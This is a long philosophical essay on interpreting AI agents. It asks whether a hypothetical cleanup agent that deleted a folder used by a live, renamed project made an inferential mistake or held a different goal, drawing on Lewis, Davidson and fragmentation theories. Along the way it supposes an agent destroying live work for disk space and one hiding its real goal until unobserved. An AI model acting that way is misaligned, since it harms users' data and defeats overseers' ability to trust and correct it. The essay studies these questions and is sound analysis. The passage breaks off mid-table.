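David Lewis posed the problem of interpretation by imagining a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact and nothing else, and asking how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He listed six constraints on the answer, four of which concern Karl's language. Under one of these four, the Manifestation Principle, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express what he believes, unless he has some special reason to deceive. Lewis admitted that he did not quite see how to state a matching principle for desires, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the A7 case by asking the agent what it wanted.

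The remaining two constraints matter most here. Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic terms, what Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected value, by his own beliefs and desires, of all the things he could have done. Under the Principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire".

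Together, these principles ask an interpreter to presume three things about the A7 agent:

- It believed what its evidence supported, which was that a live project used A7.
- It wanted what it ought to have wanted, which was more space with live projects left intact.
- It did what its beliefs and desires gave it most reason to do.

These claims can't all be true of an agent that deleted A7. An interpreter who gives up the claim about evidence has to explain the deletion as a failure of inference, and one who gives up the claim about wants has to explain it as the result of a different goal. An interpreter who gives up the claim about action has to say that the agent knew A7 was in use, cared about that, and deleted it anyway, through a slip or something like weakness of will.

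Rationalization alone doesn't favor either a mistake or a different goal. In the earlier arithmetic, the agent deletes the folder when *pL* < *s*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to a live project using the folder, *L* is how bad it considers the damage, and *s* is the value of the space. Either a low *p* or a low *L* could therefore explain the deletion. Rationalization favors a different goal only if we also assume that the agent believes what its evidence supports. Since the agent has read both documents, *p* should be close to 1, so the deletion makes sense only if *L* is smaller than *s*.

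Charity can also favor attributing a false belief, because Lewis did not want interpreters to credit Karl with every truth. He asked them to make allowances for Karl's history, and to ascribe even those "errors which we think we would have made" with the same evidence and training. Under the test he suggested, some common method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some common set of basic values should also yield our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his. If a sensible reader could have missed the link between Heron and Kestrel, an interpretation that gives the A7 agent an ordinary desire and a false belief can pass this test.

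But Lewis's allowance also covers desires. He noted that training may affect both whether Karl has learned to avoid hasty generalizations and whether he has learned to like raw eel. Suppose developers rewarded the A7 agent for every gigabyte it freed. We would then expect it to have a strong desire for free space, and ascribing that desire to it is no less charitable, in Lewis's sense, than ascribing an oversight. Charity therefore supports whichever defect the agent's history makes easier to understand. This is a different rule from giving the agent the benefit of the doubt about its motives, which some people also call charity.

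Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises do equally well. In such a case, perhaps including the confused desires of a compulsive thief, there may be no fact about which compromise is right. He was far less willing to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

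### Does either principle come first?

We could try to settle the conflict by always giving one principle priority. If Rationalization always has priority, every action makes sense given the agent's own beliefs and desires, and there are no failures of reasoning left to find. We would have to explain Watson's glance at Moriarty's note by some odd desire. Rationalization is also too easy to satisfy. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) discusses an imaginary agent, devised by the philosopher J. R. G. Williams, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she actually does. Her actions are trivially the best of her options. An interpreter guided only by Rationalization could attribute the same certainty to the A7 agent and explain the deletion without any goal.

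Always giving priority to Charity, in the popular sense of presuming good motives, is no better. If an agent deleted forty folders belonging to live projects, we would have to conclude that it had made forty mistakes. Nothing it did could count as evidence of a bad goal, which is dangerous when we are investigating software that may have one.

The obvious alternative is to balance the constraints against each other. Hattiangadi (2014) models each constraint as a ranking of the possible interpretations of Karl, and argues that each constraint alone picks the wrong one, because Karl is neither perfectly rational nor omniscient. Elliott describes a later version in which the constraints are like voters with different preferences. One ranks interpretations only by how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence, another only by how well his attitudes make sense of his behavior, and the correct interpretation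 is the best compromise between them.

Elliott thinks this misrepresents Lewis, because neither voter takes account of what Karl would have done if he had received different evidence. Someone can be afraid of clowns even if they never meet one, and part of having that fear is being disposed to run if they do. Lewis's later work combines evidence and behavior in a single requirement, which he called fit. Let *P* be a probability distribution over possible worlds that encodes how the agent forms beliefs, and let *U* be the value it places on each world. After the agent receives evidence *e*, its probabilities are *P*(· | *e*). The pair *P* and *U* fits the agent if the agent would respond to any *e* it might receive by doing whatever has the highest expected value according to *P*(· | *e*) and *U*.

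The table shows how that works for an imaginary A7 agent in three situations. The middle columns show what an ideal reasoner with each goal would do, and the last column shows what the agent does.

| Evidence the agent has | Wants space with live projects intact | Wants space, whatever the damage | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two facts, in documents far apart | Keeps A7 | Deletes A7 | Deletes A7 |
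| The two facts, side by side next to the folder list | Keeps A7 | Deletes A7 | Keeps A7 |
| A direct statement that a live project uses A7 | Keeps A7 | Deletes A7 | Keeps A7 |

The user's goal doesn't fit the top row, where an ideal reasoner would have put the facts together, and the goal of making space no matter what doesn't fit the other two. If these three rows were all we had, we should prefer the user's goal plus a mistake because the user's goal fits more rows, not out of kindness to the agent. If the agent had deleted A7 in every row, the goal of making space no matter what would have fitted all three.

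Lewis knew that many pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior equally well, so he added what Elliott calls principles of humanity, related to but distinct from Grandy's. These are presumptions against attributing bizarre beliefs or desires. Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. He also ruled out desires with arbitrary conditions attached, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday. In Elliott's reading, fit takes priority, and the principles of humanity are mainly used to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

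That ordering is more defensible than ranking Rationalization over Charity or the reverse, but applied strictly it gives the wrong result in our table. We could attribute to the agent a desire to spare live projects only when the facts about them appear close together in its text. This desire fits all three rows perfectly, but it only redescribes the agent's mistake as something it wants. If fit always comes first, this explanation beats the ordinary desire plus a mistake, and we never apply the principle of humanity, which could exclude it.

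Lewis could avoid this problem because he didn't require perfect fit. Elliott collects passages, many of them from letters, in which Lewis says that real people cut corners and that common sense credits them with only "a modicum of rationality". If we count interpretations as tied when they all fit well enough, the ordinary desire and the gerrymandered one are tied, and the principle of humanity favors the ordinary one. The goal of space at any cost is already ruled out because it is wrong two times out of three. However, "well enough" is vague, and Lewis gave no exact threshold. Hattiangadi and Stefansson raise a more technical objection to the theorems that decision theorists use to derive an agent's probabilities and values from its preferences. They argue that every such theorem has at least one of three defects, one of which is that its conditions are too demanding even for perfectly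 rational agents.

### How much irrationality an agent can have

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak tried to say how much rationality an agent needs. He rejected ideal consistency as a requirement by calculating how much computation it would take. Checking *n* independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table requires 2ⁿ rows. Even if a computer checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, it could not finish the table for 138 beliefs in twenty billion years. Cherniak's minimal agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, and it sometimes removes contradictions from its beliefs when they arise.

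One of Cherniak's examples closely resembles the A7 case. Smith believes that an open flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has an open flame. He doesn't want to die, but he holds the match near a gas tank to see whether the tank is empty. We don't conclude that Smith is suicidal. Cherniak explained such lapses by the structure of human memory, in which only a small part of what a person believes is active at any time. We can therefore make sense of Smith's lapse without revising our view of what he wants.

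Psychological experiments make it even harder to presume ideal rationality. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% of respondents chose the second answer, although it can't be more probable than the first. This is the kind of error that Elga and Rayo considered too basic to allow. Defenders of charity reply that many respondents took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. On that view, they were like an A7 agent that misread its instruction.

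Stephen Stich used such experiments to argue that people can have beliefs and still reason badly, so no principle of interpretation can rule this out. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he also argued that whether we can interpret a creature depends on how similar it is to us. On this view, if an agent's thinking is too strange for us to describe in terms of belief and desire, that shows a limit of our vocabulary, but not necessarily that the agent is irrational.

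Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett drew a more practical conclusion in *Rationality and Charity* (1983). Their versions of the principle range from a rule against assuming in advance that people are irrational to a ban on ever interpreting them that way. They rejected the ban, partly because people who never admit that reasoning goes wrong have no reason to improve it. Their preferred rule allows judging people irrational given an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they go wrong. For A7, an investigator following this rule would need evidence of how the agent lost the connection between two names, and could not simply say "It must have got confused."

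Davidson answered such critics by arguing that error makes sense only against a background of largely sound thought. If we say that some ancient people believed the earth was flat, we have to credit them with many true beliefs about it, such as that they were standing on it. Without enough of those true beliefs, we would no longer be describing a mistake about the earth. Likewise, to say that the A7 agent was wrong about whether a live project used the folder, we have to suppose that it could tell folders from projects and had some grasp of what deleting does. An agent confused about all of this would just be producing commands, without any belief about A7 that could be false.

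This answer is persuasive, but it fits both explanations. An agent can be largely rational and still make a mistake about one folder, and an agent with a different goal must be largely rational too, since it can't ruthlessly pursue disk space without understanding what takes it up. Davidson also allowed for real irrationality, which he explained by dividing the mind into partly independent regions, so that a desire in one could cause an action that went against the person's overall judgment. The critics are right that particular inferences can fail, and Davidson is right that they can't nearly all fail, but we can't use either claim to determine whether this inference failed.

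### Agents with a different history

These principles were made for interpreting people. Lewis assumed Karl was human, and his appeal to common values depends on that. Elliott remarks that Lewis would surely have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so much of its conduct may look familiar, but it has had no childhood and has never been hungry or tired. It has also been through a training process that rewarded particular behavior for reasons its developers may have got slightly wrong. The presumption that an agent wants roughly what we want therefore has much less support for a language model than for Karl, and any support it does have comes from what we know about the training.

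Grandy's test also becomes unreliable in two ways. First, we readily forgive a person who read two documents an hour apart and forgot one of them, but both documents may still be in the text from which the A7 agent computes its next command. If so, the agent didn't forget, even if it failed to use what was there. Second, software can make errors that no person would make. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person with the same false belief would normally do both.

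The editing may have caused that asymmetry, and Chalmers treats it as a weakness of the method. But it illustrates a possibility that matters for A7, which is that an agent might go easily from Heron to Kestrel and much less easily from Kestrel to Heron. By human standards, a system that gives the right answer in one direction obviously knows the two are the same project, so its failure in the other direction looks willful.

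In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They warn against the "Performance–Existence Fallacy", the assumption that poor performance shows a lack of mental capacities. Children invent facts and walk out of conversations, but nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to deny that humans have minds just because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Cappelen and Dever reply to critics who point to language models' hallucinations, planning failures and fragile reasoning that humans have all of these too.

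The argument is convincing on the question of whether a system has a mind. A bizarre deletion doesn't show that the A7 agent had no goals, nor, by the same reasoning, that it had a bizarre one. But the comparison with humans can mislead an investigator who wants to know why a particular failure happened. A tired administrator and a language model can both lose track of names for different reasons, so a remedy that helps the administrator may do nothing for the model.

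Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, look for guidance in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to interpret strange behavior in other cultures. An anthropologist who sees a seemingly pointless ritual may suspect that the participants are irrational or that she has misunderstood its purpose. Browning and Theunissen favor pragmatic and pluralist approaches, which don't require an interpreter to explain everything an agent does in the same way. They argue that these approaches also help us see when behavior really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. In the A7 case, if the program had trimmed the rename out of a long text, we could explain the deletion by that trimming and most of the cleanup by the agent's goals. Strictly, the deletion would not be an inferential failure, because the agent would no longer have had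 the information it needed.

We also need to decide which agent we are interpreting. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected his earlier paper by saying that Karl's attitudes depend partly on what his inner states do in other members of his kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In normal 58Cs, a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number in register 17. The same state may have different effects in a calculator that left the factory defective. Lewis held that a defective calculator in that state still has that number in the register, because that is what the state is for calculators of its kind.

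The comparison fits software only in part. Copies of a language model run on the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, so a fault in one copy is normally in all of them, and there are no sound copies to compare it with. The copies differ mainly in the text they have been given. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who apply interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants, think this difference makes each conversation a separate agent. Goldstein repeats this view in a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, where he calls it misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

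An investigator can use both Goldstein's view and Lewis's, though they seem at odds. Lewis proposed finding the best scheme for translating inner states into attitudes across a whole kind, then applying it to one individual at one time. So we could study thousands of sessions to learn what a pattern of activity in the model usually does, then check whether that pattern was present when this agent deleted A7. The beliefs and desires would still belong to this session. Lewis conceded that it can be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, and the choice matters here because a scheme drawn from all of the model's conversations might poorly describe an agent forty steps into a cleanup.

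### Interpretation from the inside

Lewis asked how the physical facts settle what Karl believes and wants. He said that this was not "any real-life task" of finding out about Karl. Chalmers observes that with AI systems, finding out is much closer to a real-life task. Davidson's interpreter works from behavior alone, and Lewis's works from all the physical facts. Chalmers adds a third project, computational interpretation, which starts from a system's algorithm, weights, internal activity and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out its beliefs and goals. Unlike with Karl, researchers can record nearly all of the computational facts about a neural network and rerun it under different conditions.

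Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities. The log has to record whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. If we knew only that the concepts *live project* and *A7* were active when the agent issued its command, we could not tell whether it judged that a live project used A7, judged that none did, or had harming one as a goal. A log with the entry "judgment: a live project uses A7" just before the deletion would be strong evidence against an inferential failure. If the entry were missing, we still could not tell whether the agent made a mistaken inference or had a different goal, because an agent that cares only about space has little reason to check whether a live project uses A7.

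Partial versions of this exist. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. The state was tied to both the evidence and the action, as Stalnaker's account of belief requires.

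Chalmers noted in early 2025 that classifiers of this kind work for states resembling belief, but that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. To train one, researchers need examples labeled with the right answer. They can check whether there is a black piece on a square, but they have no independent record of what a system wanted. In A7's case, we are therefore more likely to learn from internal evidence what the agent had worked out than what it cared about. To infer its desires from its beliefs and actions, an interpreter still has to assume some degree of rationality.

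Philosophers also disagree about how much we can learn from a system's internals. Cappelen and Dever deny that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, can help us discover the mental states of language models. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* examines a method in which researchers list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, and classify an internal state by the only list it satisfies. The paper argues that what it calls ecological worries undermine the use of interpretability tools for this purpose, even in paradigm cases. According to its title, interpretability needs behavior too. That seems right for A7 at least, since we can't call an internal state a desire for space without some evidence of what the agent does when it is in that state.

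Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may turn out very different from ours, but he still expects them to follow some version of the rule that an agent does what it believes will bring about what it desires. He thinks this rule is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. When a system's answer changes with the wording of the question, he suggests that it may have no stable belief, only something like beliefs relative to a context. If the A7 agent calls Heron a live project when asked about Kestrel and a dead one when going through folders, describing its beliefs as relative to context may be more accurate than saying either "It knew" or "It didn't know".

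An interpreter of the A7 agent therefore needs to presume that its commands usually serve some goal, given the information it acts on, because both explanations depend on that presumption. Any further presumption about its reasoning should be based on how similar systems handle similar tasks. Skill at mathematics, for example, is a poor guide to whether an agent will notice that a project has been renamed. A missed inference is a less plausible explanation for an agent that has correctly handled forty renamed projects in long cleanups than for one that has never encountered a renamed project.

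## Explaining why the mistake happened

If an investigator decides that the A7 agent made a mistake, they have explained very little until they can say why it made this mistake with this folder. If they can only say "It got confused", they can't tell the user whether the next folder is safe.

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police lineups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. Another witness picks out beardless men and helps draw a bearded face. Calling both witnesses "confused" about the beard conveys little, because we would predict different behavior from each. Similarly, one A7 agent might tell the user that Kestrel is live and then delete its folder, while another might say that Kestrel has ended and leave the folder alone.

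### What an error theory needs

An account of why an agent made a particular mistake is an error theory. (In ethics, the same name refers to the unrelated view that all moral claims are false.) Suppose we propose that the A7 agent began its cleanup by listing every folder with the status of its project, read about the renaming of Heron only later, and then worked from the old list. This is a good error theory if it has four things:

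- **A mechanism.** The agent consulted a list that was out of date, which explains how it could read about Kestrel and still delete A7.
- **Independent evidence.** The log contains the list, with A7 marked "Heron, inactive". We would have this evidence even if the agent had never deleted the folder.
- **Predictions of other mistakes.** The agent should go wrong about other projects whose status changed after it wrote the list. Some of these errors should waste space, because the list will still show some finished projects as live.
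- **Predictions of when the mistake will not occur.** If the agent reads about the renaming before it writes the list, it should keep A7.

Grandy's principle of humanity requires only that the error be one we could understand making. This requirement is too weak here, because a mistake can be easy to understand and still not be the one the agent made.

Without further requirements, an appeal to error can protect any claim about an agent's goal from refutation, because we can invent a belief that makes almost any action a sensible way to pursue that goal. Suppose someone claims that the A7 agent wants to fill the disk. They could say it deleted A7 because it thought the delete command makes a second copy, and stopped after thirty folders because it thought the disk was full. Nobody would believe this, but no deletion contradicts it. We could also describe an agent that spared forty live projects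 as a saboteur that kept mistaking live projects for dead ones. An investigator makes the same move by adding a new mistake for every bad deletion to defend the claim that the agent has the user's goal. An explanation that appeals to error needs to trace many errors to a few causes, and those causes must not be able to explain every possible error.

### Information available for one task but not another

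Fragmented belief is one possible explanation for the mistake. Elga and Rayo use an access table, which lists choice situations and the information immediately available in each. They compare this kind of limited access to a phone book. A hacker who has a number and wants a name needs a book sorted by number, even though the ordinary book, sorted by name, contains the same listings.

A small access table for the A7 agent might look like this:

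| What the agent is doing | Information available to it |
|---|---|
| Answering a question about Kestrel | Kestrel is live and used to be called Heron |
| Answering a question about Heron's files | Heron keeps its files in A7 |
| Choosing folders to delete | A7 is large and belongs to Heron |

In the bottom row, nothing connects A7 with a live project, so an agent that wants to protect live projects could still delete it.

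Elga and Rayo stay neutral about what keeps the rows separate, so the table can supply predictions but doesn't yet describe a mechanism. Egan suggests part of what is missing, an account of the evidence each fragment responds to. In his power cut story, the man updated his beliefs about the television but not about the computer. If every fragment took in all new evidence, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they came to differ. The out-of-date folder list would explain the difference between A7's fragments, because the news about Heron never reached it.

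Different fragments can also guide different actions at the same time. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker about Ron, who plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. An agent could likewise write the user an accurate summary of Kestrel's status and, in the same step, issue a command without taking that status into account.

### Information the agent did not process

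A rival view is that the agent's beliefs were undivided and included all the facts, but it did not do the work needed to use them together. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* illustrates this with an imaginary device, the ENT-machine, which takes in two logical formulas and applies a rule of inference to the first. If it reaches the second formula within a fixed time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it just stops. The machine may find that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, but run out of time before getting from *s*₁ to *s*₃.

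This avoids the objection that an agent would automatically believe every consequence of what is in a single fragment. It could therefore explain a case that fragmentation handles badly, in which the agent writes both facts about Heron in one line and deletes the folder in the next. It also fits Schwarz's observation in *Logical omniscience* that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. If each step takes work, we should expect this limit, and we should also expect the A7 agent to fail more often if Heron had been renamed three times instead of once.

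The actual A7 inference is short, though, so an investigator would still need to explain why the agent failed to make it. Perhaps it was issuing hundreds of commands without reasoning between them.

Language models seem to carry information that doesn't reach their output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a test of the model Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated hazardous cases from benign ones with a score of 98.2%, where 50% is chance, but the model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a 53-point gap, even though the first measures how well the classifier ranks cases and the second is the share of hazards caught. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses.

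Giving models more room to reason provides better evidence that processing matters. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required an external tool. Some models correctly judged that they needed the tool but didn't call it. In the version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking stage, this mismatch was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse, in which the model judged wrongly but acted correctly. In the version with a thinking stage, the difference was 1.96 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but can't follow it. Having a separate program run the algorithm avoids this failure.

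These gaps aren't always evidence for the processing view over fragmentation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. However, the researchers obtained these reports by querying the model separately, and answering a question and choosing a move are different situations in an access table. The failures therefore fit both views, and Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of each one.

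The two views do differ about information that could never guide the agent's behavior. If beliefs are fragmented, each fragment must guide behavior in some possible situation, whereas a system can carry unprocessed information that it couldn't use in any situation. So if no question or task could get the A7 agent to act on the fact that Heron became Kestrel, fragmentation would be the wrong explanation.

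### Stopping the search too soon

The agent may also have stopped thinking before it made a connection it was able to make. Elga and Rayo treat thinking further as one of an agent's options, with its own drawbacks and benefits. In their example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a very complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first, and Moriarty hopes he will make a snap decision. Watson instead works through the sentence piece by piece and declines the bet.

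The A7 agent could similarly have deleted the folder at once or first checked who used it. In the earlier arithmetic, deleting A7 gained space worth *s* and risked a loss *L* with probability *p*. Let *c* be the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. For an agent that would keep the folder if it found a live project there:

- Deleting at once has an expected value of *s* − *pL*.
- Checking first has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*s* − *c*, because the agent gains the space only if the folder turns out to be unused.
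- Checking is therefore better when *c* < *p*(*L* − *s*).

With *s* = 1, *L* = 50 and *p* = 0.01, a check is worthwhile if the effort it takes is less than 0.49. If the agent thinks *p* is only 0.001, the limit falls to 0.049, and the agent may reasonably skip the check. A careless agent with *L* = 0.5 would delete the folder whatever it found, so a check is worth nothing to it.

Stopping early is not always an innocent mistake. The agent may have stopped because it underestimated the risk or because the check took a lot of work, but it may also not have cared about the answer. Indifference becomes a more plausible explanation if the agent skips checks that take a single quick command, even after being told that many projects have new names.

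An agent can also stop thinking early without deciding to. Elga and Rayo point out that deciding whether to think also takes thought, so at some point an agent has to act. Some systems may routinely settle on an action early. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Among the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its text, its preference nearly always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Choosing moves on a grid is much simpler than cleaning up a disk full of projects, but if a cleanup agent works similarly, it could write a correct sentence about Kestrel after it has settled on deleting A7.

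### When a desire causes the error

So far, the agent's desires have contributed to the mistaken inference only when it didn't care enough to check. Donald Davidson described irrationality in which a desire itself causes the error. His essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004) begins with an ordinary action. A man throws a branch from a path into a hedge because he thinks it might trip someone. His belief and his desire to prevent accidents cause the action and also make it reasonable.

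In wishful thinking, a desire causes a belief without giving any reason to think it true. Davidson's example is a young man who believes he has a well-turned calf only because he wants to have one. The belief pleases him, so he has a motive for holding it but no evidence for it.

One person's desire can cause another person's action without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to visit my garden, you may come to see the flower without knowing that I wanted you to visit. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen within one mind if it has partly independent parts. Each part would be fairly coherent, but one could affect another without giving it a reason.

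On this account, the A7 agent's desire for space might have caused it to believe that nobody needed the folder, or to drop the thought about Heron before following it through. This would be an inferential failure caused by a desire, so we would expect the agent's errors to mostly favor deletion. It would overlook new names when they would protect a large folder, but readily notice them when they show that a project has ended. We would expect an agent with an out-of-date list to make errors both toward deleting folders and toward keeping them. (The section on real incidents covers cases of self-serving reasoning.)

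Davidson admitted that dividing the mind "still leaves much unexplained", including why the division developed. The philosopher John Heil thought the division was also unnecessary, at least for explaining someone who acts against their own better judgment, because a desire can simply have more force than the person thinks it deserves. Amen replies in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* that this describes the behavior but doesn't explain how someone can knowingly violate their own principle of acting on their best judgment. If an agent concluded that A7 should stay and deleted it anyway, Heil's description may be enough for an investigator, who can then look for an unusually strong pull toward freeing space. But it doesn't cover an agent whose desire changed what it concluded. To explain that agent, we need Davidson's idea that a desire can cause a belief without supporting it, whether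 or not the agent has separate parts.

Amen also quotes a warning from Davidson that applies to error theories generally. If we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into "a concealed form of rationality", but if we attribute incoherence too freely, we lose the background of rationality we need to recognize a mistake. The calculation about checking A7 shows the first danger. If skipping the check was the best choice given what the agent wanted and believed, its reasoning about whether to check contained no mistake. Someone who says "It glitched" about every bad deletion attributes incoherence too freely.

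### What to expect from a direct question

Suppose we stop the agent just before it deletes A7 and ask, "Does a live project use this folder?" We should expect different answers depending on what went wrong:

| Explanation | Likely answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The information was in separate fragments | An immediate yes, if the question brings the facts about projects to bear; otherwise no | How we word the question |
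| The agent did not process the information | No, or a guess, if it has to answer at once; yes, if it can work through the steps | Time and room to reason |
| The agent stopped searching too soon | Yes, after looking again | Whether it treats the question as a reason to look |
| A desire for space caused the error | No, or an excuse for treating the folder as unused | How much it needs the space |
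| The agent has a different goal: space, whatever the damage | Yes, if it works out the answer and reports it honestly | Whether it has a reason to hide the answer |

A yes is compatible with every row in the right circumstances, so we learn little from it alone. We learn more by comparing answers to differently worded questions, or by checking whether the agent still deletes the folder after saying yes. The access table has no row for this question. An investigator who favors fragmentation should add one and fill it in before asking, because afterwards they could make any answer fit.

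### Can fragments explain anything?

The main objection to fragmentation is that we are free to add rows. Egan warns that if we can vary an agent's beliefs as finely as we like from one situation to another, we can find fragments to fit any behavior. If the agent deletes forty folders belonging to live projects, we could give it forty fragments, each with the belief that one particular folder is unused, but that would only be a more complicated way of listing what the agent did.

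Bjerring and Tang raise a similar problem about extreme fragmentation. Suppose someone knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot, it has many fountains. If we can always put the relevant rule of inference in another fragment, we can't even predict that they will conclude that Rome has many fountains. Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, calls it ad hoc to treat every missed conclusion as fragmentation. For example, a chess player who misses a winning move still knows the rules and where the pieces are.

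Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in an access table should be narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behavior as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. "Choosing folders to delete" could be a row in the A7 table, because it applies to many folders and implies that the agent will overlook other renamed projects too. "Choosing whether to delete A7" would be too narrow, because it would apply only to the mistake we wanted to explain.

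Egan describes two further ways to limit fragments. The first requires them to correspond to something in how the agent stores information. The second relies on the general principles of interpretation, which also limit the beliefs and desires we can reasonably ascribe. Elga and Rayo don't adopt the first, partly because they want to say that creatures with very different minds can have the same information. That is a good reason in philosophy, but an investigator of one agent should use this stricter requirement where possible. A saved list, a summary of earlier work or a separate set of notes can show where two facts were separated. If both facts were in the same short text and nothing else separated them, the processing view is a better place to start.

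We also need to limit the processing view by specifying how much processing the agent can do and which tasks should be too much for it. Otherwise, "it didn't process the information" could excuse any bad deletion.

### Holding a different goal to the same standard

Saying that an agent wanted something else can explain as little as saying that it got confused. An agent that wanted A7 gone would delete A7, but attributing that desire to it doesn't help us predict anything else it would do. A different-goal explanation therefore needs the same four things as an error theory.

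An explanation that attributes the mistake to a different goal should include how training could have produced that goal. The reward per gigabyte imagined earlier could have produced it. So could practice disks on which the intended goal and the wrong one always led to the same behavior, as in CoinRun's training levels. But if the developers penalized the agent for every live project it damaged, and the practice disks were full of renamed projects, the explanation would need another source for the goal, such as an instruction the agent picked up during the session.

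Training records can provide independent evidence, because they show what the developers rewarded before anyone knew about A7. But they can establish only that the goal could have developed, so we also need to see the agent pursue it in other cases. An agent that wants space regardless of what is lost should delete large folders clearly marked as live, and it may discard the largest files first when someone asks it to tidy a photo library. It should mostly leave empty folders alone, even when they are obviously obsolete.

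Okcu and colleagues tested the preferences they ascribed to their model in a similar way. They inferred from some of its moves how much it valued each position on the grid, then used those values to predict moves they had held back. The values inferred for the model after it had reasoned correctly predicted 45.2% of these moves. That is better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing at random among four directions, but still wrong more than half the time. Developers who infer a goal from one afternoon's deletions should run at least this kind of test before they retrain an agent to remove it.

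Defenders of the different-goal explanation can also avoid refutation by saying that the agent is pretending. If it spares forty live projects, they can say it may be hiding its real goal until nobody is watching. AI systems may sometimes do this, so we can't dismiss the idea. But anyone who proposes it needs to say what leads the agent to hide its goal and predict what it will delete when that condition is absent. Otherwise, they could treat every folder it spares as more evidence that it is pretending.

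## Weighing the explanations with probabilities

Once both explanations make definite predictions, we can compare them using probabilities. We estimate how likely the A7 agent was to delete the folder under each explanation, then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each explanation is now. The arithmetic is easy, but we can't get some of the numbers by watching the agent, no matter how long we watch.

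### Any goal can fit any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn what people want by observing them, given that people often act irrationally. Their answer applies equally when people observe a software agent.

They describe an agent as a pair. The reward *R* assigns a number to every action in every situation and stands for what the agent wants. The planner *p* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward into behavior, so it includes all of the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the agent does in each situation:

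*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows this policy completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Even then, for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is simply to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward it is given. So whatever the A7 agent deletes, some planner would make its behavior consistent with the earlier claim that it wants to fill the disk.

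Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because the same actions remain best. Two different rewards may lead a perfectly rational agent to act the same way in one environment, but we can tell them apart by watching the agent in enough others. The ambiguity from irrationality is worse because watching the agent in more environments may not reduce it.

The obvious response is that most of these planners are absurd, and that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. By that measure, three absurd pairs do very well:

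| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for A7 |
|---|---|---|
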